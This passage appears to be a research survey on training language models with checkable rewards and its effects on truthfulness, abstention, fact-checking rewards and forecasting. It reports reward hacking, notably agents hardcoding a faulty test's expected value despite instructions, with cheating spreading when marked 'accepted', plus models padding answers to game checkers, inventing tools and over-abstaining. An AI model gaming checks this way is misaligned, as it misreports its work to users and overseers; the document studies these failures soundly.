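An answer key confirms only that the final answer matches the stored one; it does not check the working. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A model that did the same in training would receive the full reward. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) cited audits of medical and chemical reasoning to warn that a correct answer does not make the reasoning shown with it valid evidence.

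A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so it certifies the program's behaviour only on those inputs. A leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass tests on 2023 and 2024 but fail on 1900. Running the code reliably exposes some falsehoods, such as a call to a library that doesn't exist. But EvalPlus, a benchmark with stricter tests, rejects programs that weaker suites accept, and Yu and colleagues note that this can change how models rank.

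### Does the training carry over to other questions?

Within days of Alpöge's announcement, Cook (2026) described in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* how he had asked Claude whether most mathematicians believed the Jacobian conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found". That had been true until a few days earlier, so the answer was probably out of date rather than invented. Still, Claude had confidently stated something false, even though a computer can confirm the counterexample in moments.

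One exchange is weak evidence, but researchers have also compared models before and after training on checkable problems. This training could plausibly make a model more or less truthful. A model that has learned to work step by step might catch its own factual errors. But almost every problem in a mathematics training set has an answer, so the model is rarely rewarded for pointing out that a question can't be answered.

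In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on unanswerable questions. They adapted one question from a puzzle in which someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers starting from 1. They deleted the starting point, which left many possible solutions. One trained model assumed there were 18 integers, did the algebra correctly and answered 37.

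The training lowered refusal rates, in some cases by more than 80%. Afterwards, none of the four models declined more than 8% of unanswerable word problems, or more than 16% of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens live. Song and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this change, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model's refusal rate on the unanswerable word problems hardly changed, at 4%.

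Every factual question in that test was unanswerable, so the jump to 99% does not establish that the training transferred from mathematics to facts. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would have scored 100%. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports excessive abstention in models that other developers had fine-tuned to abstain. Fine-tuning raised one 3-billion-parameter model's correct abstentions from 36% to 89%, but the resulting model attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. The model before fine-tuning correctly answered 43% of the questions that the fine-tuned model skipped.

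*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain from answering when they should, using 20 datasets that included false premises, stale facts and missing context. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. Both had learned by imitating written reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about checkers. The test of the Tulu 3 models is more useful because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. Post-training as a whole improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the last stage, which used verifiable rewards, reduced it. A language model with 88% accuracy judged the answers, so small differences between stages may be noise.

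### Factual accuracy before and after

A model that answers more often does not necessarily know less. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with their starting models, or with the closest relatives available, on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after for six of the pairs. "Imitation" means fine-tuning on written reasoning.

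| Reasoning training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then verifiable rewards | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Imitation, then verifiable rewards | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Verifiable rewards only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Verifiable rewards only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
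| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models trained by imitation and then with verifiable rewards improved on both tests, but the pairs also differ in size, data and reward, so the two-stage training may not be the reason. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only on verifiable rewards were prone to repetitive loops and to final answers that did not match their reasoning. Part of MiMo's collapse may therefore come from these faults rather than from lost knowledge. Accuracy also counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

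*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports the opposite trend on three benchmarks, for a group of model pairs that included DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Both results can be right, because SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts, while HaluEval, one of the three benchmarks, tests how well a model judges answers it did not write.

### The case for a hidden cost

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that training with exact checkers works, but that published results overstate the gains and hide a loss of reliability. They attribute this to unequal numbers of attempts, greater willingness to answer, and test questions that leaked into training data. When they averaged 32 single attempts under standard settings, one small model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from the reported 46.7% to 30.9%.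 Another model's score rose from 50.0% to 51.6%.

To check whether test problems had leaked into training data, Tu and colleagues showed models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 58% of an older set and to none of the problems from a 2025 competition. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised older problems. The 2025 problems are also harder, which could explain part of the gap.

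Their evidence on willingness to answer bears most directly on truthfulness. An ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 factual questions unanswered. A version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 76, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions all three attempted, accuracy was 17.4%, 17.5% and 17.1%, respectively. The reasoning versions were far more willing to answer, but they did no better on those shared questions. Nearly all of this increase in willingness appeared in the version that had only imitated reasoning, so we can't attribute it to the checker.

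DeepSeek's models don't fit this pattern. From V3 to R1, unanswered questions fell from 480 to 81, but accuracy on the questions both models attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, and calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.32. R1 attempting more questions can't explain the higher accuracy on this shared set, although Tu and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to that. R1 seems to have become more accurate and better calibrated on the shared questions, but its training changed too many things at once to credit the verifiable rewards alone.

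Tu and colleagues want every claimed gain to be backed by a comparison with equal numbers of attempts, a check for leaked questions, and figures for abstention, calibration and accuracy on shared questions. They don't think the drawbacks are inevitable, and they cite evidence that longer training with suitable rewards can produce solutions that repeated sampling from the starting model does not.

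Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a study in which one specified change improved reasoning but reduced factual reliability, with other training choices, test questions and graders held constant. They found none. They point out that this leaves the claimed trade-off unresolved and does not show that the training is harmless.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models to do things that required a missing tool, such as giving the current time in a town, and counted how often the models made up a tool or its output. The rate rose as they trained Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics alone. The researchers then trained two copies on tool use with the same data, reward and settings, but required only one to write out its reasoning first. The original model invented tools in 34.8% of cases, the copy without reasoning in 41.4%, and the copy with reasoning in 90.2%.

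But the copy that reasoned also learned the task better, earning an average reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning more from the reward. The size of the effect also varies widely between models. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, about four extra responses out of 296. When the prompt offered an irrelevant tool, switching on reasoning raised the rate from 36% to 57%.

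### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Models often notice that a question is unanswerable before they answer it. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a problem about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem gives the per-minute rate after the sixteenth minute but omits the earlier rate. A reasoning model typically writes that the rate is missing, assumes one, and states a price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a missing premise, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

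Li and Gu gave the model ten training updates on that single problem. They used no answer key and instead trained the model to match its own behaviour under a prompt that told it to abstain from unanswerable questions. Correct abstention rose from 47% to 86% across tests that included history and graduate-level science, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%. The gain disappeared when they trained on the same problem with the missing rate restored. These results fit the view that outcome rewards had taught the model to answer anyway, without removing its ability to detect missing information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) includes abstention in the verifiable reward and also rewards the model for clarifying the problem after it declines.

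### When a weak checker accepts a cheat

If a test contains a mistake, a program can pass by returning the test's expected value instead of solving the problem. This is reward hacking, and it is also misleading, because the program is presented as a solution when it isn't one.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how such cheating spreads between AI agents (sessions of a model working with tools). The 17 experiments, published in November, involved 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

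Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, each automatically labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. That rate is far below 94%, so rejection probably helped, but it is well above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid suggests that agents take an "accepted" label as permission and that the record also shows them how to cheat. The second explanation would account for agents copying rejected cheats, since the code still makes the faulty test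 pass. Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was labeled "accepted".

On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. The gap was much smaller, 39% against 32%, when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

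Stricter checkers don't remove the incentive to cheat. The Next Web article *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar problem among agents working together on proofs in Lean.

Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so the experiments show only how a false verdict affects other agents that can read it. Whether accepted cheats would cause lasting changes if they entered a training set remains an open question. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

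## Training against retrieved documents on general facts

Most factual questions have neither an answer key nor a test suite. If someone asks a chatbot who Marie Curie was, the reply may contain dozens of claims, some of them false. Researchers have built checkers that look up each claim in Wikipedia or on the web. They first used the results to compare models and choose training examples, and in 2025 they began using them as rewards in reinforcement learning. These checkers are slower and less exact than proof assistants. They also test whether a claim agrees with published documents, which is usually but not always the same as whether it is true.

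### From a long answer to a score

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later work followed. The researchers asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people, and annotators split each biography into *atomic facts*, short sentences with one piece of information each. Other annotators checked every fact against English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the average share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. Splitting matters because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also automated the scoring with document search and a language model.

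FActScore has two limits that matter in training. It ignores what an answer leaves out, so a biography that states only one correct fact scores 100%. It also treats every sentence as a set of checkable claims, which suits biographies but not most other writing.

SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps that rewrite vague references and drop irrelevant claims. But *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE still extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" as claims. SAFE also turned one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, each counted separately.

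Their own method, VeriScore, starts with a language model that reads the answer one sentence at a time, with the neighbouring sentences for context. It writes out only claims that describe a single event or state, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. Software then enters each claim into Google and collects the titles and snippets of up to ten results. A language model decides whether those results support every part of the claim. If $S$ of the $T$ claims have support, the score combines precision, $P=S/T$, with a measure of detail, $R=\min(S/K,1)$, where $K$ is the median number of claims that models make in reply to that kind of prompt:

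$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

### Paying for the share of supported claims

The original VeriScore software takes about two minutes to check one answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, with 32 graphics processors reserved for the judging model. (Another way round the problem is to avoid searching during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted about 33 searches for each VeriScore reward and 52 for FActScore, and replaced them with checklists and reward models prepared in advance.)

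The accuracy part of Chen and Kulikov's reward is $S/(T+1)$, where the extra 1 avoids division by zero. Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and died in 1936. Her life inspires us all." The checker ignores the last sentence, which leaves five claims, including a false one about the year of Curie's death, which was 1934. The table compares this answer with four variations, assuming the checker makes no mistakes.

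| Answer | Share supported | Continuous reward, $S/(T+1)$ | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims, one false | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Date of death corrected | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Date of death left out | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| False date kept, ten true facts about Warsaw added | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Only "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

Under the continuous reward, padding the answer with facts about Warsaw raises the score more than correcting the date does. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the padded answer scores zero, but the single sentence about Warsaw gets the same score as the full, corrected biography. The all-or-nothing reward also discourages long answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a five-claim answer is free of errors 77% of the time, and a thirty-claim answer only 21% of the time.

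Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on six sets of open-ended questions. A reward for precision alone raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 69.7%, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a bonus for the number of supported claims raised precision further, to 74.5%, but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. The model had learned to pad its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. Its answer identified him as an immigration attorney, stated that the model had few details about his work, and then gave a long, accurate account of immigration law.

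On its own, the checker rewarded true statements even when they didn't answer the question. To correct this, a third reward term added a bonus when a language model judged the answer better than the original model's. With that term and the precision reward, the preference rate rose to 54.4%, precision was 68.1%, and the average answer contained 29 supported claims, up from 23.5.

### Paying only when nothing is contradicted

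*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) tested a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. The reward is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer at once instead of checking claims one by one, which makes the reward two to four times faster to compute than VeriScore.

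The researchers collected the documents before training. They took factual prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they searched Google using a reference response and saved up to ten web pages, dropping prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search retrieved the eight saved passages that best matched each new answer. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour.

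The table gives their results for the larger model. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other subjects. PopQA contains short questions about often obscure people and things, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Measure (%) | Before training | Continuous VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, biographies | 76.2 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| Unsupported claims, other long answers | 47.6 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
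| Unsupported claims, average | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| Win rate on open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The average for long answers fell by 39.3% in relative terms. The abstract also reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative drops are about 62% and 43%. A third reward, a language model's rating of overall quality, made long answers slightly worse, with 65.4% of claims unsupported. Correcting a factual error in one sample answer raised this rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

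For the 8-billion-parameter model, Binary RAR's advantage over the continuous reward in long answers was small and came almost entirely from biographies. The smaller model showed a larger advantage, with 37.7% of claims unsupported under Binary RAR and 46.9% under the continuous reward. For the larger model, Binary RAR's advantage was clearer on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers for overall quality. But the continuous reward in this comparison seems to have lacked the relevance bonus that Chen and Kulikov had added to address this loss of quality. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, which may partly explain why Binary RAR preserved the model's skills.

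The version that worked combined a single judgement of the whole answer with a strict pass or fail. Two versions with only one of these features still reduced the quality of answers. One gave a reward of 1 whenever VeriScore exceeded one half, and the other had the judge rate the whole answer from 0 to 10.

### Why the model kept answering

After training with Binary RAR, the larger model declined 55% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40% on PopQA and from 49% to 61% on GPQA. The share of all PopQA questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told it to guess instead of abstaining, it did as well as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

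This is better than the reward alone would suggest. On a short question, Binary RAR gives a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or "I don't know", so abstaining has the higher expected reward unless the model is certain. As in Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention task, long enough training should produce a model that declines to answer nearly every question. Stopping early and penalizing drift from the original model both counteract this. In one comparison, when the researchers reduced the penalty from 0.003 to 0.001, the model began writing very short, uninformative answers.

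With a suitable penalty, the model shortened its biographies mostly by removing claims that the documents didn't support. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) later trained several models with Binary RAR and found much less benefit. It scored them with VeriScore's $F_1$, which counts both precision and detail, so the score should rise clearly if a model keeps its correct claims and removes most of the others. Qwen3-8B's average over five benchmarks rose only from 65.6 to 65.8, and its score on biographies from 39.9 to 40.1. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.1, but it reached 68.0 with the continuous reward. The two teams used different judges and may have trained differently, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it makes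 the advantage of an all-or-nothing reward look less secure than the first paper suggests.

### Checking short answers, reasoning and drafts

Other researchers have changed what the checker compares answers with. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses only short questions with reference answers. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1, the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed for a confidence target of one half. The model may read web pages before it answers, but the checker, also a language model, computes the reward by comparing the answer with the reference. False or irrelevant pages can therefore lead the model to a wrong answer without affecting how that answer is graded.

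On CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages, training cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without the pages, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but correct answers also fell, from 40.1% to 38.7%. The training seems to have taught the model to use documents better and to decline to answer when it had none. A reward that treated abstention as an error produced more correct answers (60.3%) but about twice as many wrong ones (39.5%).

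The result depends heavily on the checker. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model got 3.6% of questions wrong and essentially none right, and declined the rest. They attribute the difference to the language model's better handling of partly correct and nuanced answers. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording would teach the model to decline, since answering earns more reward on average than declining only if the checker accepts more than half of the attempts.

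*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's written reasoning against documents, to avoid rewarding correct answers that follow from invented facts. The reward function splits the reasoning into atomic facts and gives a score from 0 to 1 for the share that a knowledge base supports. It adds 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, plus 1 for the right format. If the reasoning score is the same either way, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds.

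After KnowRL training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's wrong answers on 300 SimpleQA questions fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Correct answers stayed at about 1.7%, or five questions. Checking the reasoning added little on this test, since wrong answers fell to 61.0% when Ren, Qiao and colleagues trained the same model with TruthRL's simpler reward. With a second model, TruthRL reduced SimpleQA errors more than KnowRL did.

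Luo and Peng's own method, calibration-aware generation, trains a model to imitate examples prepared with the document checker. VeriScore rates each step in a model's reasoning, and software labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to use only the reliable steps. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the edited answer together. After training, it labels its own steps without searching, so its reasoning can include a doubtful claim that its answer leaves out. In a second stage, smaller models learn from a larger model's corrections to their attempts.

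Qwen3-8B's average $F_1$ rose from 65.6 to 70.6 after both stages, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 61.5 to 71.8 after the first. When Luo and colleagues trained the Llama model without the labels, its average was about 68. When they kept the labels but not the edited answers, it was about 65, so the labels and the edited answers both contributed. Randomly changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made the model's answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, with GPT-5 as the judge in the final scoring, so part of the gain could come from learning to score well on VeriScore rather than from becoming more accurate.

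### When documents are wrong, missing or copied

FActScore is designed to measure whether a chosen source supports a statement. Min and colleagues argued that readers should judge a statement against a source they trust, and they assumed that the source would not contradict itself, but Wikipedia sometimes does. They examined 30 claims by the search-based system Perplexity that annotators had marked unsupported. For one claim, about the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala, a table in Wikipedia correctly listed one debut-director award for the film *Kick*, while the article's text referred to "various" awards and cited a news story that didn't support this. Annotators had mislabeled three of the other claims.

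The figure of one faulty entry in 30 comes from a sample that contained only claims annotators had rejected, so it doesn't show how often Wikipedia supports a false claim. That mistake is more harmful in training because the model is then rewarded for a falsehood.

Missing evidence is much more common than contradiction. Song, Kim and Iyyer had people compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. For the other 42%, the evidence was inconclusive, usually because no result covered some part of the claim. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a model loses reward for stating a true but poorly documented fact. Binary RAR doesn't penalize them, which means a model can invent a claim that no document addresses without losing reward.

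The difference could be large. In that sample, 144 claims lacked support, but the search results clearly contradicted only nine of them and gave mixed evidence on seven more. A perfect judge that looked only for contradictions would therefore have caught at most 16 of the 144. (Binary RAR searches longer passages from saved pages, so its share may well be higher.)

Binary RAR's training data also favours well-documented subjects, because the researchers dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. Models make more mistakes on obscure subjects. In Min and Krishna's tests, the share of ChatGPT's facts that were supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. The improvement on biographies suggests some of the training carries over, but every person in that test had a Wikipedia page.

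Several documents can also share one mistake. If a widely copied web page said that Curie died in 1936, ten search results might repeat the date, and VeriScore would count the claim as supported. It does not trace where each page got its information, so it does not distinguish ten copies from ten independent sources. Documents can also be out of date. A store of documents saved before July 2026 would support the claim that nobody has found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and a model that correctly said otherwise could lose its reward.

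The judge is a language model, so it can misread even good documents. FActScore's automatic version estimated a system's overall score with an error of less than 2%, but mistakes on individual claims can cancel out in an average. A reward depends on the verdict for each answer, and a judge that consistently favours a certain style trains the model to use that style. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own model. They used one version of VeriScore in training and another in the final test, but this is only a partial safeguard because both versions follow the same steps.

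### Do errors move where the checker can't find them?

Training against a checker could reduce the errors it finds but leave the errors it misses, or even increase them. A checker that relies on retrieved documents is likely to miss errors in claims that no page covers and in statements too vague for it to extract.

Binary RAR is a good test of whether errors simply move to claims that documents don't cover, because its reward lets those claims pass. The final evaluation was stricter and counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination, so the measured rate would have stayed high if the model had replaced contradicted claims with undocumented ones. Instead, the average number of unsupported claims in a biography fell from about 21 to 5, so the errors did not simply move, at least in biographies.

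The evaluation measures vagueness less well, since a checker that extracts claims can miss a statement too general to count as a claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues show an example in which the model trained on the continuous reward gave broad advice where the Binary RAR model gave details. They also tried a continuous reward that penalised only contradicted claims, and the model trained on it produced true but less relevant statements. Such vague answers are less useful, though not necessarily false.

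*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested directly whether training leaves errors that are harder to detect, but with pictures and human checkers. The researchers used volunteers' answers and response times to sort false statements about images into obvious and elusive ones. Calling a cloudy sky clear is obvious, while calling a boat wooden may be elusive because the picture doesn't clearly show the material. They then trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B with a reward for correct answers alone, and its accuracy on their questions rose from 61% to 77%. Ten people judged 100 of the model's false descriptions from before training and 100 from after. They detected 70% of the first set and 60% of the second.

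The model's error rate fell from 47% to 19% on questions about obvious falsehoods and from 67% to 43% on questions about elusive ones. Obvious errors fell faster, so elusive errors made up more of what remained. This could happen without any obvious errors turning into elusive ones. Still, a mistake from the more accurate model is, on average, harder for a user to notice.

Pang and colleagues then increased the penalty for wrong answers on questions that people had found hard to check. Accuracy on those questions rose to 65%, and people detected 77% of the false descriptions. This correction required knowing the right answers to questions that people often got wrong. A document checker can't supply the right answer when its sources don't cover a claim, so the same correction would need evidence from elsewhere. An equivalent test for document-based training would have people research a sample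 of the claims that the checker had passed, using sources that the checker couldn't access. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues left out human validation because they estimated that it would cost about $4 per answer.

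## Training on the outcomes of predicted events

A document checker can compare a claim only with published text. No published text contains the outcome of a future event, so a forecast has to be checked against what happens. Since 2025, several teams have used such outcomes as training rewards, and their models give better probabilities than they did before training. It is less clear how much these models learned about the world rather than about how forecasting questions usually turn out, and whether the improvement extends to claims that aren't forecasts.

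### The training loop

*Future-as-Label* describes a simple version of the loop:

1. The researchers freeze a collection of news articles at a certain date and write a yes-or-no question that later events will settle.
2. The model reads only articles published by that date, reasons about them and states a probability.
3. A separate language model, the resolver, reads later news and records whether the event happened.
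4. The log score converts the probability and the outcome into a reward.
5. GRPO updates the model, using four forecasts for each question.

The researchers use events that have already happened, so they don't have to wait for outcomes. They choose events from after the end of the model's training text and hide everything published after the forecast date. The resolver, Gemini 2.5 Flash, doesn't receive the forecast, so persuasive wording can't affect its verdict. The model could still learn a consistent bias from the resolver, for example if the resolver recorded "no" whenever it found no report of an event.

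The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 293 later questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, barely worse than the untrained model. A Qwen model seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training, and the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored 0.239.

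All four authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company, though they have released the data and the trained model for others to check. More seriously, they did not compare the trained model with a simple statistical correction of the untrained one. If the untrained model was mainly overconfident, a formula that pulled its probabilities towards 50% might have achieved some of the gain.

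### A lucky answer can beat a careful one

An event gives only one yes-or-no result, however many considerations went into the forecast. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance, and a model generates two answers. In one it weighs the evidence properly and gives 0.7, and in the other it misreads an article and gives 0.95. If the event happens, their Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.0025, so the careless answer scores better and GRPO reinforces all of it, including the misreading. If the event doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.90. The careless answer scores better seven times in ten, but it does so much worse the other three times that its average penalty is about 0.06 higher. Training should therefore favour the careful answer in the long run, although it may take many events for the average to outweigh the luck.

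The standard version of GRPO removes this protection because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In a group of these two answers, every win counts as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever its size. The careless answer wins more often than it loses, so training favours it even in the long run.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The model was also given news headlines from before the forecast date. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division step, only 7.9% were that extreme, but some answers switched between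 English and Chinese or contained gibberish. The researchers added penalties that reduced these faults but did not eliminate them. They also showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it had effectively learned the outcome.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, proved a more general result for questions with any number of possible outcomes. Let $q(k)$ be the probability that the evidence supports for outcome $k$, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's forecasts would earn if $k$ happened. In large groups, standard GRPO pushes the model's forecast towards

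$$\tilde q(k)\propto\frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

instead of $q(k)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If half of a large group says 0.7 and the other half says 0.95, the target in the example rises from 0.7 to about 0.92. In experiments with the open model GLM-4.5-Air, the division worsened both the Brier score and the log score but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. The harm was almost entirely to the stated probabilities.

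### How many events does it take to tell?

The same luck makes forecasters hard to compare. Suppose two forecasters answer the same $n$ questions, their true Brier scores differ by 0.01, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The average difference then has a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt n$. For a gap of 0.01 to reach the usual 5% significance level, it must be 1.96 standard errors wide:

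$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.15}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 860.$$

Even with 860 questions, a test would miss a true gap of this size about half the time by chance. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,770 questions.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues tested models on 1,265 forecasting questions, with lower scores being better. Their best system used seven forecasts from a model trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 generated ones. It scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the same model before this training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Its 0.011 lead over o1 was statistically significant, but a second trained model's 0.010 lead was not. Polymarket's prices at the same moments scored 0.151, much better than any model.

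Asking about the same event several times yields more training data from it. Ye and colleagues had GLM-4.5-Air search for news and forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, then scored each forecast against the outcome. This produced 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events. Their main test used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The model scored 0.731 before this training, 0.668 after training on one date per event, and 0.626 after training on several. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Scores for the same event aren't independent, though, because a surprising outcome worsens the score of every sensible forecast of that event.

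### Does the choice of score matter?

In theory a developer could use any proper scoring rule as the reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested five on GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the 7,076 training questions and all other settings the same. The table shows the results on 965 later questions.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
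|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The Beta(2,8) score is most sensitive to errors at low probabilities, and the Beta(8,8) score is most sensitive to errors near 50%. Beta(8,8) therefore barely distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%, and training with it left the model almost as badly calibrated as before. In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so forecasting 28.5% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

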